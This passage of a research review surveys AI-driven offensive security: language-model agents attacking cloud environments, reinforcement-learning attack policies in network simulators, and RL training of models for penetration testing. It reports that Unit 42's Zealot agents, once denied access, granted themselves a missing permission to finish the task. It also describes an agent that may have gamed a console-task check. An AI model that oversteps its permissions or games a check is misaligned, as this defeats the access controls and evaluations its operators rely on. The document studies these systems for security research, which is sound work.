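### Tests on cloud targets

The tests that come closest to an attack on a real cloud use language-model agents. In April 2026 Unit 42 described Zealot, a group of such agents in which a supervisor directs three specialists, one each for networks, web applications and cloud services. Its researchers built an isolated environment with deliberate weaknesses in Google's cloud and told Zealot in a few sentences to extract sensitive data from a database. Zealot found a way in and obtained a credential, but was denied access when it tried to read the data.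 It then found another route, which involved giving itself a permission it lacked, and completed the task.

The result shows that the attack can work, but Unit 42 gives no success rate over repeated runs. It built both the agents and the target, and it does not name the models. People also had to step in when an agent got stuck, such as when one spent a long time examining an address that a human could see was irrelevant. Unit 42 concludes that such agents create no new kinds of attack but exploit known misconfigurations faster.

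AISI's two-week exercise is stronger evidence, because nobody had planted the flaws. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to the institute's platform, which runs in Amazon's cloud, and had to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a chain of five steps that led to other users' work and data, for less than £150 in usage costs. AISI's engineers had not known of the underlying misconfiguration and thought that a routine review would probably have missed it. Both the autonomous agents and a model working under a security researcher found it. A third approach, in which models only read the source code, produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting them took more human time than either of the other methods. The exercise did not test whether an agent could have gained a researcher's access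 from outside.

Wiz, a cloud security company, measures success rates in its benchmark *Cyber Model Arena*. The benchmark includes 20 challenges with misconfigured clouds, which cover Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's services and Kubernetes, according to Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*. The best combination of model and harness, Gemini 3 Pro in Google's own harness, solved 40% of these challenges, counting the best of three attempts at each. The same model solved 30% and 15% in two other harnesses, so the harness made more difference than most changes of model. With only 20 challenges, though, each one accounts for five percentage points.

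These scores probably understate what agents can do now, because the newest model on the list, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer current. It solved 90% of the benchmark's API challenges but only 30% of its cloud challenges. The agents had no internet access, so the cloud challenges presumably imitate cloud providers' APIs instead of using the real ones.

General-purpose agents also have trouble with permissions when they work for the cloud's owner. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and a specialised product from Sola Security on questions about a company's cloud. Asked which attack paths lead to privileged roles, the two coding agents scored 0.44 and 0.46, and the specialised product scored 0.83. The gap suggests that performance depends heavily on how a tool organises information about permissions, as it does in the work of Hu and colleagues.

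None of these tests shows what RL contributes, because none compares the same model with and without RL training. Research that does train policies with RL rarely involves a cloud. McFadden and colleagues sort the 66 papers they reviewed into nine areas, none of which is cloud security, and judge that 27 of the papers use a test environment that is at least partly oversimplified. *NASimJax*, from 2026, still trains on simulated networks of 16 to 40 machines.

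When researchers apply RL to cloud security, they usually use it for defence. *Adaptive Security Policy Management in Cloud Environments Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a defender for cloud settings and leaves an RL attacker to future work. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) uses RL to decide which decoy systems to launch in Kubernetes, based on the last ten observations of each suspected attacker.

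Some attack research runs on cloud software without targeting the cloud itself. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) lists two projects, MHBench and Incalmo, that test language-model attackers on networks built with OpenStack, a free system for running a private cloud. The projects contain real vulnerabilities but offer no interface for RL. Because each target is a network of several machines, an agent can succeed by moving between them without interacting with the permissions of the underlying cloud.

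Practice on real machines is slow and expensive, which explains much of this gap. *Automating Privilege Escalation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that on a full Windows virtual machine, the commands for one escalation could take more than a minute even if the agent made no mistakes, and that training may require thousands of episodes. Researchers could rent many copies of a cloud target and train on all of them at once, but they would pay for every copy and have to restore its permissions after each episode.

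## What have attack policies learned in simulated networks, and does it carry over to real ones?

Researchers train most attack policies in simulators because practice on real machines is slow and expensive. They tested the first policies on the same network used for training, and later began testing policies on networks they had not encountered. Some policies now do well on unfamiliar networks, provided those networks come from the same simulator. Few researchers have tried attack policies on real networks, so there is much less evidence about how they perform there.

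### What the simulators represent

Schwartz built NASim (Network Attack Simulator) in 2018. In the simulator, machines in the same subnetwork can all communicate with each other, while firewalls control which services machines outside it can reach. Each service has exactly one matching exploit, with a cost and a probability of success. NASim omits switches, routers and any software the attacker has no exploit for. A scan always returns a correct list of a machine's services. Schwartz also gave the agents a list of the machines and a map of how the subnetworks connected from the start, reasoning that a client who orders a penetration test can supply this information.

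Microsoft's CyberBattleSim includes stolen credentials, which the original NASim lacks. The attacker searches the machines it controls for the names of other machines and their passwords. In *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction*, Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024) used a version of CyberBattleSim with firewalls, passwords that open several machines, and passwords that no longer work because their owners changed them.

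Neither simulator runs real software. In the experiments below there is also no defender who notices the attacker and responds.

### Two ways to train a neural network

Most of these experiments use one of two families of algorithm. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. After a step, the algorithm computes a better estimate,

y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′),

and adjusts the neural network to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a))². Q̂ is an older copy of the neural network, which Schwartz's version replaced every 1,000 steps. Without this copy, each adjustment would also move the target. The algorithm keeps a memory of past steps, 10,000 in Schwartz's version, and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive steps of one intrusion are too similar to each other.

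*Actor-critic* methods train two functions. The actor gives each action a probability, and the critic estimates the value V of the current situation. After an action, the algorithm computes the *advantage*,

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. Suppose the critic values the current situation at 40, and the agent runs a scan that costs 1 and reveals a machine worth attacking, which raises the value to 60. Without a discount, the advantage is −1 + 60 − 40 = 19, so the algorithm makes that scan more likely in similar situations. A3C, or asynchronous advantage actor-critic, runs many copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own environment, and combines what they learn in one shared neural network. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually has a critic too, and it limits how far a single update can change the policy.

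### Results on familiar networks

Schwartz tested a DQN and two versions of Q-learning with a lookup table on three simulated networks. Each network had 16 machines, five exploitable services and two sensitive machines, which an attacker could reach by compromising at least three machines. The agents trained for two minutes on a laptop, then had 30 attempts of up to 500 actions each. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent compromised both sensitive machines.

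| Network | Random actions | Lookup table (better-scaling version) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Single site | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Standard design | 40% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that acted at random solved the single-site network 97% of the time, so the number of actions is a more informative measure than the success rate. Each action subtracted one point from the score and each sensitive machine added ten, so the random agent's best score on that network, −49, corresponds to 69 actions, and the DQN's best score, 17, to three.

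The attack requires three exploits, so three actions leave none for a scan. The DQN could skip scanning because it had learned during training which exploit worked on which machine, but an intruder new to the network would not know this.

Schwartz also increased the size of the network while keeping the training time at two minutes. The DQN's performance fell rapidly beyond 18 machines, while the better lookup table did well up to 33. When the number of exploitable services rose to as many as 51 on an 18-machine network, the lookup table stayed close to the best possible result and the DQN did little better than random. Much of the gap is due to the time limit, because the DQN completed about 4,000 training episodes on the standard network and the lookup table about 240,000. The tests also barely measured a neural network's main advantage, which is that it can apply its experience to new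 situations.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) uses the term *singleton testing* for testing a policy on the problem it trained on. Such a test can confirm that the policy has solved that problem, but not that it can handle a change. The practice continues in *Hacking Distributed Energy Resource Power Plant Infrastructure using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where Fragkos and Jones modelled the network of a solar power plant in NASim, with five machines behind firewalls. Their trained agents reached each goal in fewer than 28 actions, while random choice and an exhaustive search needed more than 200. Because the agents had trained in the same environment and the other two methods used no information about the network, the result shows that training outperforms guessing, but not that it outperforms a planner.

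### From rearranged machines to new networks

In *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) noticed in early trials that their agents memorized a single network and skipped the scans, so the researchers rearranged the machines. Each of their three scenarios had four target positions, some empty, which gives 24 arrangements. The attacker had to exploit flawed services in the first scenario, read a password from unencrypted traffic in the second, and use a password from one machine on another in the third.

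Each arrangement of a scenario is the same network with different addresses, but the DQN could learn only one arrangement. None of 384 versions with different settings could learn two. Q-learning with a lookup table solved all 24 arrangements of the first scenario, 14 of the second and 16 of the third. A3C solved all 24 of each, and after much longer training a single A3C agent solved all 72.

The comparison is unfair because the DQN trained for at most a million steps, while the A3C agents trained for eight million and the agent that solved all 72 arrangements trained for 200 million. Other researchers have obtained better results with DQNs, so the failure does not show that the method is unsuitable.

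Unusually for the time, Becker and colleagues compared their agents with Penbox, an automated tool that follows a hand-written decision tree. The table shows the average number of actions.

| Scenario | Fewest possible | Penbox | A3C trained on one scenario | A3C trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed services | 9 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| Unencrypted traffic | 6 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
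| Reused password | 6 | 23.5 | 13.5 | 21.5 |

The agent trained on all three scenarios needed more actions than Penbox in the first scenario and only slightly fewer in the third. It needed about two to three and a half times the minimum number of actions, although Becker and colleagues call its attack paths optimal. They concede that a list matching exploits to services might make RL unnecessary in the first scenario.

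They then withheld some of the 24 arrangements from training. To solve all 24, an agent needed to train on at least 20 in the first scenario, 12 in the second and 18 in the third. This is modest generalisation, since the agent trained on most of the arrangements in two of the three scenarios. The second and third scenarios also contain two identical empty positions, so each has only 12 distinct networks, and some of the "unseen" arrangements may have been copies of ones in training.

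Terranova and colleagues set a harder test in the same year, with networks of 50 to 100 machines. Earlier designs gave the neural network a block of inputs for every machine, so a policy could not move to a network of a different size. The new design shows the agent two machines at a time, a source it controls and a possible target, along with a few totals such as the number of credentials found. Besides attacking, the agent can switch to another source or target. The same neural network can therefore handle 50 machines or 100, although the agent spends many steps switching.

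The researchers generated 500 networks, sorted them by how easily an attacker could move through them, and dropped the group with the fewest openings. They used 60% of the networks in each remaining group for training, 20% to choose the best version of the policy, and 20% for the final test. They trained six algorithms, each 20 times per group. PPO did best, and methods that learn a policy directly generally beat methods that learn values, such as DQN. A2C, an actor-critic method, scored worse than a random agent in more than a quarter of its runs.

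The table shows how PPO performed on test networks of medium difficulty, depending on how many steps it could take.

| Measure | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack paths discovered | 61.3% | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| Reachable machines taken over | 58.8% | 64.5% | 68.7% |
| Shortest possible sequence as a share of steps taken | 28.4% | 21.4% | 18.1% |

The figure of 80% of attack paths is less impressive than it sounds, because an attack path in this experiment is a single link, where a flaw on one machine reveals a working credential for another, rather than a whole route to a target. The policy also needed more than five times as many steps as the shortest sequence that would have taken over the same machines.

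Still, the policy worked on networks it had never seen. Policies also transferred between levels of difficulty. Those trained on one level and tested on any other took over 51% to 65% of reachable machines in 500 steps, a similar range to policies tested on their own level. But every network had the same four vulnerabilities, and a new vulnerability would require a new action and further training.

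### What the policy remembers

Simon and colleagues studied in 2025 how a policy should keep track of what it has found. For every episode, their version of NASim generates a new network of five to eight machines, two of them sensitive. Each observation contains only the result of the latest action, so an agent that scans one machine and then another no longer sees the first result. They compared plain PPO, which has no memory, with four versions that have one. One receives several recent observations at once. Two use neural networks designed to learn what to remember. One of these is an LSTM, which carries a compressed memory from step to step, and the other is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

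The fourth version simply keeps notes. If Oₜ is the current observation, the record of everything found so far is

Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ),

taken entry by entry. Because the simulator writes a positive number for each fact discovered and zero for everything else, nothing drops out of the record. The agent sees this record next to its latest observation.

The note-keeping version earned the most reward and settled on a good policy after about a million training steps, compared with two million for the transformer and four million for the others. Terranova and colleagues had also found that an LSTM made PPO perform worse, in a simulator where the agent's input already showed which vulnerabilities it had tried.

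Three of the versions finished in 15 to 20 steps on average, despite large differences in behaviour. The transformer never scanned and tried one exploit after another, while the note-keeping version scanned first and chose a matching exploit.

Brute force works here because the simulated network is so small. With two operating systems and two services, there are only four exploits to try on each machine. The agent loses three points for each exploit and one for each scan, so trying all four exploits takes 12 points off its score, compared with 5 for two scans and the right exploit. With hundreds of exploits, trying them all would be hopeless, and on a defended network it would be very noticeable.

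Simon and colleagues also measured how much memorisation harms a policy. They trained one note-keeping policy on four fixed networks and another on networks newly generated for each episode. The first scored higher in training, averaging 195 points, but failed badly on 100 new networks. The second averaged 167 points both in training and on new networks.

Even the second kind of policy can learn a quirk of the simulator. Most versions did best on networks with seven machines. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the network generator, which puts the seventh machine in a predictable place. With eight machines, the generator adds another subnetwork, and nearly every version did worse.

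Other researchers have tried to shorten training by building in human knowledge. *Knowledge-Informed Auto-Penetration Testing Based on Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine* (Li, Dai and Yan, 2024) divided lateral movement into subtasks, such as finding credentials and then using them, and gave each its own reward. Agents trained more efficiently with this guidance than without it, and more detailed guidance worked better. But an expert has to write the guidance, and a policy that follows it may be less likely to find a route the expert did not think of.

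### Eleven common faults

These experiments are hard to compare because each uses its own networks, actions and rewards. Simon and Mees (2024) reviewed autonomous penetration-testing agents in a paper also titled *SoK* and concluded that such differences make it difficult to judge the state of the field.

McFadden and colleagues examined the methods themselves. They checked their 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, for 11 faults in modelling, training, evaluation and deployment. Two reviewers assessed each paper separately and agreed on 81.5% of their judgements, and the team settled ambiguous cases in the paper's favour. Every paper had at least two of the faults, and the average was 5.8. Three of the most common were:

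| Fault | Clearly present | Partly present | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof that training had converged | 42.4% | 28.8% | 71.2% |
| No proper analysis of variance between training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% | 66.7% |
| Partly hidden problem treated as fully visible | 30.3% | 30.3% | 60.6% |

Training has *converged* when further practice no longer changes the policy much. If researchers stop earlier, they may report the behaviour of a half-trained agent. RL also depends heavily on chance, so two runs with identical settings can produce very different policies, as Terranova and colleagues found with A2C. Because of this variance, a good result from a single run may be luck. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and preferably 20 or 50.

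These shares describe deep RL in security as a whole. The review does not list the faults of individual papers, so readers can't tell whether the six on penetration testing are better or worse than average.

The experiments above meet these standards to very different degrees. Schwartz trained each algorithm once on each of the three fixed networks. Becker and colleagues reported the best agents from a search over 1,296 combinations of settings, which shows what is possible but not what a typical run achieves. Terranova and colleagues used 20 runs per group, and Simon and colleagues used five per method after a separate search for good settings.

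McFadden and colleagues tested how much a modelling fault matters by correcting one in an existing agent that looks for flaws in web pages, then retraining it. The original gave some different attack inputs the same description, so the agent could not always tell what it had just tried. Describing these inputs separately lengthened the description from 47 numbers to 53. Over 20 runs, the average share of flaws found rose from 75.2% (95% confidence interval 59.4% to 90.9%) to 85.3% (76.7% to 94.0%).

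McFadden and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but the two intervals overlap widely. If the two sets of runs are independent, the interval for the difference extends from about −8 to +28 percentage points, so chance could explain the improvement. The narrower second interval still suggests that the clearer description made training more reliable. The agent tested web pages, not networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

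A second experiment, by McFadden and colleagues, is more informative about simulators. They trained agents to find flaws in how web applications pass input to their databases. One group trained only on applications that accept any input, and another also trained on applications that filter it first. On unfiltered applications, the first group found 88.7% of flaws and the second 88.5%. On filtered ones, the first found 29.8% and the second 41.1%. Testing only on unfiltered applications would have overestimated both groups and missed the benefit of training on filtered ones.

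Some of an agent's success may also have nothing to do with learning. Schwartz's random agent had a success rate of 97% on the single-site network. When McFadden and colleagues trained agents to disguise malicious programs, choosing at random from the same list of changes already worked well. Half of the papers they reviewed did not fully separate the policy's contribution from that of the actions its designers supplied.

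### Where a simulated success can fail

One part of the gap between simulation and reality is the quality of the policy's observations. In NASim, a scan returns complete and correct results. Becker and colleagues point out that their agents trained in a "perfect world", without timeouts, crashes or lost connections. A real scan may miss a service because a connection failed, or report a decoy set up by defenders. Someone also has to convert the results into exactly the row of numbers the policy expects. If a failed scan is recorded as "no service found", the policy may ignore the only machine it could have attacked.

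The policy picks each action from a fixed list. Its neural network has one output per action, so it has no output for an exploit that appeared after training. Terranova and colleagues suggest retraining only the last layer of the neural network when a new vulnerability appears, which would save time. But a longer list also requires more exploration, and somebody still has to write the new exploit and connect it to the policy. Becker and colleagues' agents are also limited to networks with the same number of machines as those they trained on.

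In the simulator, whether the action works then depends on a made-up probability. Simon and colleagues set the success rate of every exploit at 0.9, and Fragkos and Jones used 0.8 or 0.9. Becker and colleagues objected that a policy mostly learns these numbers, and that there is no good source for them. Searching the internet for vulnerable services would not provide one, because it would miss services inside private networks. They therefore made exploits in their simulator always work if the target had the flaw and never work otherwise.

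Hoffmann's objection to repeated attempts shows how much this can matter. Suppose 80% of real machines have a flaw, and the simulator represents this as a success probability of 0.8 on every attempt. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% in the simulator, but 80% in reality. Over a path of five such steps, the policy succeeds 96% of the time in the simulator and 33% on the real network. It also may not have learned to look for another route, because in training it could always try again.

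Finally, an attacker's actions on a real network can provoke a response. None of these policies trained against defenders who investigate alarms, block accounts or disconnect machines. Terranova and colleagues subtracted points for suspicious behaviour, but the attacker kept its access. If each action had a 0.1% chance of alerting someone who then ended the intrusion, an attacker would complete 20 actions unnoticed 98% of the time, but 1,500 only 22% of the time. This overstates the risk for Terranova's policy, because its switches between machines send nothing over the network. Even so, a policy that does well in an undefended simulator may be of little use on a defended network.

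A small assumption about opponents, such as who moves first, can matter as much as leaving opponents out. McFadden and colleagues tested the effect of move order on trained defenders in a simulated network, where the best possible score is zero. Defenders trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Real attackers and defenders do not take turns, so a policy that relies on the order has learned something true only in the simulator.

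### Attempts to close the gap

Training on varied networks has the best evidence behind it. Simon and colleagues isolated the effect by experimenting with fixed and changing networks, and Terranova and colleagues found that a policy can cope with much larger unseen networks. *NASimJax* continues this work and tests methods that automatically select suitable training networks. It argues that simulators need networks that differ in structure and require difficult decisions, more than they need superficial realism.

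However, the new networks in all of these tests come from the same generator as the training networks. Variation helps a policy handle whatever the generator varies, such as a machine's position or services, but not departures from the assumptions all the generated networks share, including that scans are accurate and that there are no defenders. According to *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026), a policy trained on a specific network learns that network's layout and where its vulnerabilities are, and performs much worse when they change. One of the paper's research questions is whether a policy can still transfer when the attacker knows only part of the real network.

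A second approach is to use *emulated* networks, which run real operating systems and services on virtual machines. CybORG combines a fast simulator for training with an emulated network for testing, NASimEmu adds an emulated network to NASim, and CyGIL trains entirely on emulated networks. In an emulated network, an exploit works only if the software actually has the flaw, whereas a simulator makes up the outcome. Emulation is much slower than simulation, though, and it doesn't automatically add realistic users or defenders.

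Evidence from emulated networks is still sparse. *The MAL Simulator*, from September 2026, modeled its scenario on an emulated network but tested its agents only in the simulator. The paper describes a proper test on the emulated network as a major project in itself, with little precedent. The agents' training included some realistic uncertainties, such as not knowing the exact size of the network. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* moved simulator-trained agents to a target network, using software that translates events and commands in both directions. However, those agents were defenders, and the researchers had built only one network.

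Li and colleagues cite earlier work that combined deep RL with a real attack tool, in which the trained agent gained administrator rights over the server that manages a network's accounts. This result shows that an attack policy can direct real software, but not how often it succeeds on networks it hasn't seen or against human defenders who respond. Becker and colleagues rebuilt their three scenarios with small physical computers to collect real data and suggested Penbox as a link between their agents and real networks, but the agent results they report come from the simulator.

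The third approach is to improve the training environment as a whole. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated network and a real one, including how its users and attackers behave, and the second is how designers turn that network into observations, actions and rewards. Even a perfect copy of a network helps little if the agent receives a poor description of it. The paper deals with defence, but the same division applies to attack, with defenders in place of attackers. The two retraining experiments by McFadden and colleagues correspond to these two parts, and the evidence for harder targets is clearer than the evidence for better descriptions.

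Hassan and colleagues' simulator does include defenders who respond, although its agents can see how suspicious the defenders are. Simon and colleagues warn that note-keeping is less reliable on networks that change, because recorded facts become false when a machine shuts down or a firewall rule changes. The record cannot correct them, since each entry keeps its highest value. A learned memory could in principle discard outdated facts, but the versions with a learned memory performed worse in their tests. Simon and colleagues leave networks of more than 20 machines to future work.

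Language-model agents avoid some of these problems because they can read ordinary program output and write commands that aren't on a predefined list. According to *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attack policies are easier to control and inspect but break down when their environment changes, while language models are more flexible but may unpredictably refuse a step and interrupt the whole attack.

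## What does reinforcement learning add to a language model's ability to attack?

Language-model agents get their flexibility from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. RL comes later, and its contribution is hard to measure because developers usually improve the training data, the model and the harness at the same time. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 change only one of these, which gives a rough answer.

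### Why researchers moved to language models

Patel and Almaiah describe DeepExploit, an early attempt to connect a trained attack policy to real tools. It used the reinforcement learning algorithm A3C to choose attacks based on banners, the short texts in which network services give their name and version, but it did not generalise beyond its training targets. A language model handles unfamiliar banners better because its training text covers many products and because new wording does not change the format of its input.

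Pretraining also makes success more likely at the start of training, so RL soon has a success to reinforce. If an attack takes six steps and any mistake ends the run, a pretrained model that makes the right choice half the time at each step succeeds about once in 2⁶ = 64 tries, compared with once in 64 million for the random policy in the earlier example.

Much of this benefit disappears if the model lacks the knowledge for even one step. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting that step right and a 1 in 2 chance on each of the other five, it succeeds on average once in 32,000 tries. RL is therefore better suited to making known techniques reliable than to teaching techniques the model hardly ever tries. Developers often narrow gaps in the model's knowledge before RL with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate recorded examples of successful work.

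### How attempts become a training signal

A verifiable reward needs a check that a computer can run many thousands of times with little computation. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) train a model to escalate privileges on Linux machines. They place a random secret in a file that only the administrator can read, and reward the model for obtaining it. The secret changes with every run, so the model can't earn the reward by memorising it.

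Other tasks are harder to check. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes general-purpose models that the Chinese company Xiaomi trained partly on reproducing known software flaws. The model has to produce an input that crashes a program through one particular flaw, but a complex program can crash in dozens of ways. CyberGym, a benchmark for this task, accepts an input if it crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. Xiaomi found that this method rejects correct answers when the repair was incomplete, and that unrelated differences between the two versions can also change the result. Xiaomi instead compares the type and location of the crash with the original report of the flaw. Checking errors do more harm in training than in a test, because RL makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

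*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) turns these rewards into changes to the model. *Pentest-R1* traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a 2024 project on mathematical reasoning. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ,

where Rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, R̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. The group average does the job of the critic in actor-critic methods, so there is no need to train a second function to estimate values.

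Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect on training.

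The basic method gives every choice in an attempt the same advantage. When an intrusion succeeds, training therefore makes a pointless scan more likely along with the steps that mattered, and it can separate them only over many more attempts.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Xiaomi discards these groups. A model that succeeds once in 64 tries fails all eight attempts 88% of the time, while one that succeeds half the time gets both successes and failures in more than 99% of groups. GRPO therefore works best on tasks that the model can already solve sometimes.

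Partial credit makes more groups useful. In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) distinguish eight levels of progress towards reproducing a flaw, because they consider rewarding only complete success too sparse. *Pentest-R1* gives a small reward for each command that runs without an error, although this could also encourage valid but useless commands.

### What Pentest-R1 achieved

*Pentest-R1* is the main open example of RL applied to a language model for penetration testing. The first stage of training uses more than 500 expert walkthroughs and rewards the model according to how closely its commands match the expert's, without running any of them. In the second stage, the model practises on capture-the-flag tasks in an isolated environment.

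The researchers tested the model on two other sets of tasks. AutoPenBench has 33 tasks, ranging from simple exercises to cases based on known vulnerabilities. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag contests. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The table shows what each part of the training contributed, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Training | AutoPenBench | Cybench |
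|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% (1) | 7.5% (3) |
| Imitation of the walkthroughs, no RL | 3.0% (1) | 7.5% (3) |
| RL on the walkthroughs only | 9.1% (3) | 12.5% (5) |
| RL in the practice environment only | 9.1% (3) | 10.0% (4) |
| Both RL stages | 24.2% (8) | 15.0% (6) |

Training on walkthroughs alone or with reinforcement learning alone let the model solve two more AutoPenBench tasks, while using both let it solve seven more. This fits how GRPO learns, since a model that has already learned from walkthroughs succeeds more often in the practice environment, which gives it more to learn from. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, also did slightly better on the benchmark than the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 21.2%.

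However, the doubling on Cybench is a gain of only three tasks, which chance could easily explain. The gain on AutoPenBench is less likely to be chance, but each version of the training has only one result, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. The starting model had also already learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by RL to reason about other subjects, so the table measures only the effect of further RL on hacking tasks.

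RL seems mainly to have helped the model finish the tasks it started. On AutoPenBench, the share of tasks it finished rose eightfold, while the share of intermediate steps it completed rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%. On Cybench, it used 31% less text than the untrained model. However, the count of intermediate steps misses progress along routes that the benchmark's designers did not foresee.

### Imitation first, RL second

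Normann and colleagues separate the effects of imitation and RL more clearly, and with more repeated runs. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They trained it first to imitate a larger model's successful runs, then with RL on automatically generated machines. They tested each version of the model 10 times on each of 12 privilege-escalation scenarios. Training excluded the passwords, file locations and programs used in the test. The original model succeeded within 20 rounds in 40.8% of runs, the model trained only by imitation in 79.2%, and the model trained with both methods in 93.3%.

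Imitation therefore added 38 percentage points and RL another 14. RL still improved reliability by cutting failed runs from 25 to 8. Most of its gain came from scenarios where the imitation-trained model took the right approach but tested too few passwords or ran out of rounds.

In *Pentest-R1*, by contrast, imitation added nothing, possibly because of the quality of the examples. Normann and colleagues used runs from a model working in the same kind of environment, and these included the model's reasoning. *Pentest-R1* used walkthroughs by human experts, whose reasoning another language model had to reconstruct afterwards.

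RL hardly improved the model's use of techniques that were not in its training. Normann and colleagues deliberately left out one family of weaknesses, those that let an intruder escape from a container to the machine that runs it, which is the scenario most relevant to a cloud. The model trained by imitation never managed this escape, and the model with RL succeeded in 2 of 10 runs. Gemma 4 31B, a model almost eight times larger, succeeded in all 10 without any of this training. Normann and colleagues suggest that the small model knew too little about containers, and that RL tends to amplify behaviour already present after pretraining.

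More RL did not solve the problem either. Success on the training machines stayed high, but success on new ones fell from a peak of 87–90% to 75–87%, depending on the reward. The result was worst when the reward included a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. Agents trained with this bonus often tried familiar exploits before they had any evidence that these would work, much like the transformer that never scanned in Simon and colleagues' simulator.

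For an attacker, cost may matter more than the success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved every run within 20 rounds, but each success cost an estimated 83 times as much as one by the small model. Normann and colleagues estimate that training the small model cost about $121, not counting their experiments with other versions. A specialised model can thus make a narrow skill very cheap, even if a general model remains more capable.

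### What larger models reveal

Xiaomi's models are a larger-scale example of these effects combined. MiMo-V2.6-Pro reproduced 94.0% of the flaws in CyberGym, compared with 40.0% for its predecessor. On ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit rather than just a crash, the score rose from 0.2% to 17.8%. Only 4% of the RL tasks were security tasks, and 68% were coding tasks.

Xiaomi also changed the training before and after RL, so these gains don't measure the effect of RL alone. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from practice on security tasks and how much from better coding. To separate the two, Xiaomi would have to train the same model without the security tasks and compare the results.

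Xiaomi does give scores from before and after RL for ordinary programming. The predecessor solved 19.0% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. The new model solved 58.4% when its main RL run began and 72.6% when it ended. Training before that run accounts for 39 of the 54 points gained, and the run itself for 14. Some of the earlier training used recorded work by agents, and RL may have contributed to that work.

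A comparison of Xiaomi's two new models suggests the same conclusion as the container scenario. MiMo-V2.6-Flash is about a third the size of Pro and was trained on the same types of RL tasks. It did as well as Pro on CyberGym, with 95.1%, but reached only 6.0% on ExploitGym. Practice in reproducing flaws may have brought both models to a similar level at that task, while building an exploit, which is harder, still depended on abilities the larger model had without that practice.

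RL does not always help. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a small agent that operated websites solved 49.1% of its tasks after supervised training. No setting of GRPO, an RL algorithm, credibly improved on this, and the more aggressive settings made the agent much worse. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) reports a modest gain for an agent that does ordinary administrative tasks in Alibaba Cloud's web console. RL raised its success rate by 6.6 percentage points over supervised training alone (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.6).

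One of the skills behind that gain could equally be goal-oriented reasoning or a mild case of reward hacking. When told to switch off automatic renewal that was already off, the supervised model did nothing and failed the check. The RL model switched renewal on and then off again, and passed. *AliyunConsoleAgent* presents this as goal-oriented reasoning, but the user already had the desired setting.

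### More attempts, better notes

More computing time can also improve a model's performance without any training. Du and colleagues measured this on 200 CyberGym tasks. In their system, a *planner* writes a short strategy for where to look and what to test, and a separate model carries it out. They train only the planner, first by imitation and then by RL. The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carrying out the strategy.

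| Method | Tasks solved | Attempts used |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 23.5% | 200 |
| Eight independent attempts | 63.0% | 1,600 |
| Up to eight attempts, with notes on earlier failures | 77.0% | 753 |
| Up to eight attempts, with an untrained planner | 72.5% | 619 |
| Up to eight attempts, with the trained planner | 84.5% | 560 |

Trying again makes the largest difference, almost 40 percentage points. If every attempt had an independent 23.5% chance on every task, eight attempts would solve 88% of tasks. The actual figure is 63% because some tasks are harder than others and the model tends to repeat the same idea. Notes on earlier failures reduce this repetition, which adds 14 points with fewer than half as many attempts.

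The trained planner scored 12 points higher than the untrained planner, but only 7.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 working from its own notes. The confidence intervals for the second comparison overlap, and the gain includes imitation as well as RL. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, eight independent attempts solved 42.5% of tasks. Using the trained planner without notes from earlier attempts raised this to only 45.5%, while notes without a trained planner gave 53.0% and both together gave 60.0%. Training therefore helped more when the planner could respond to earlier failures, adding 7 points with notes and 3 without.

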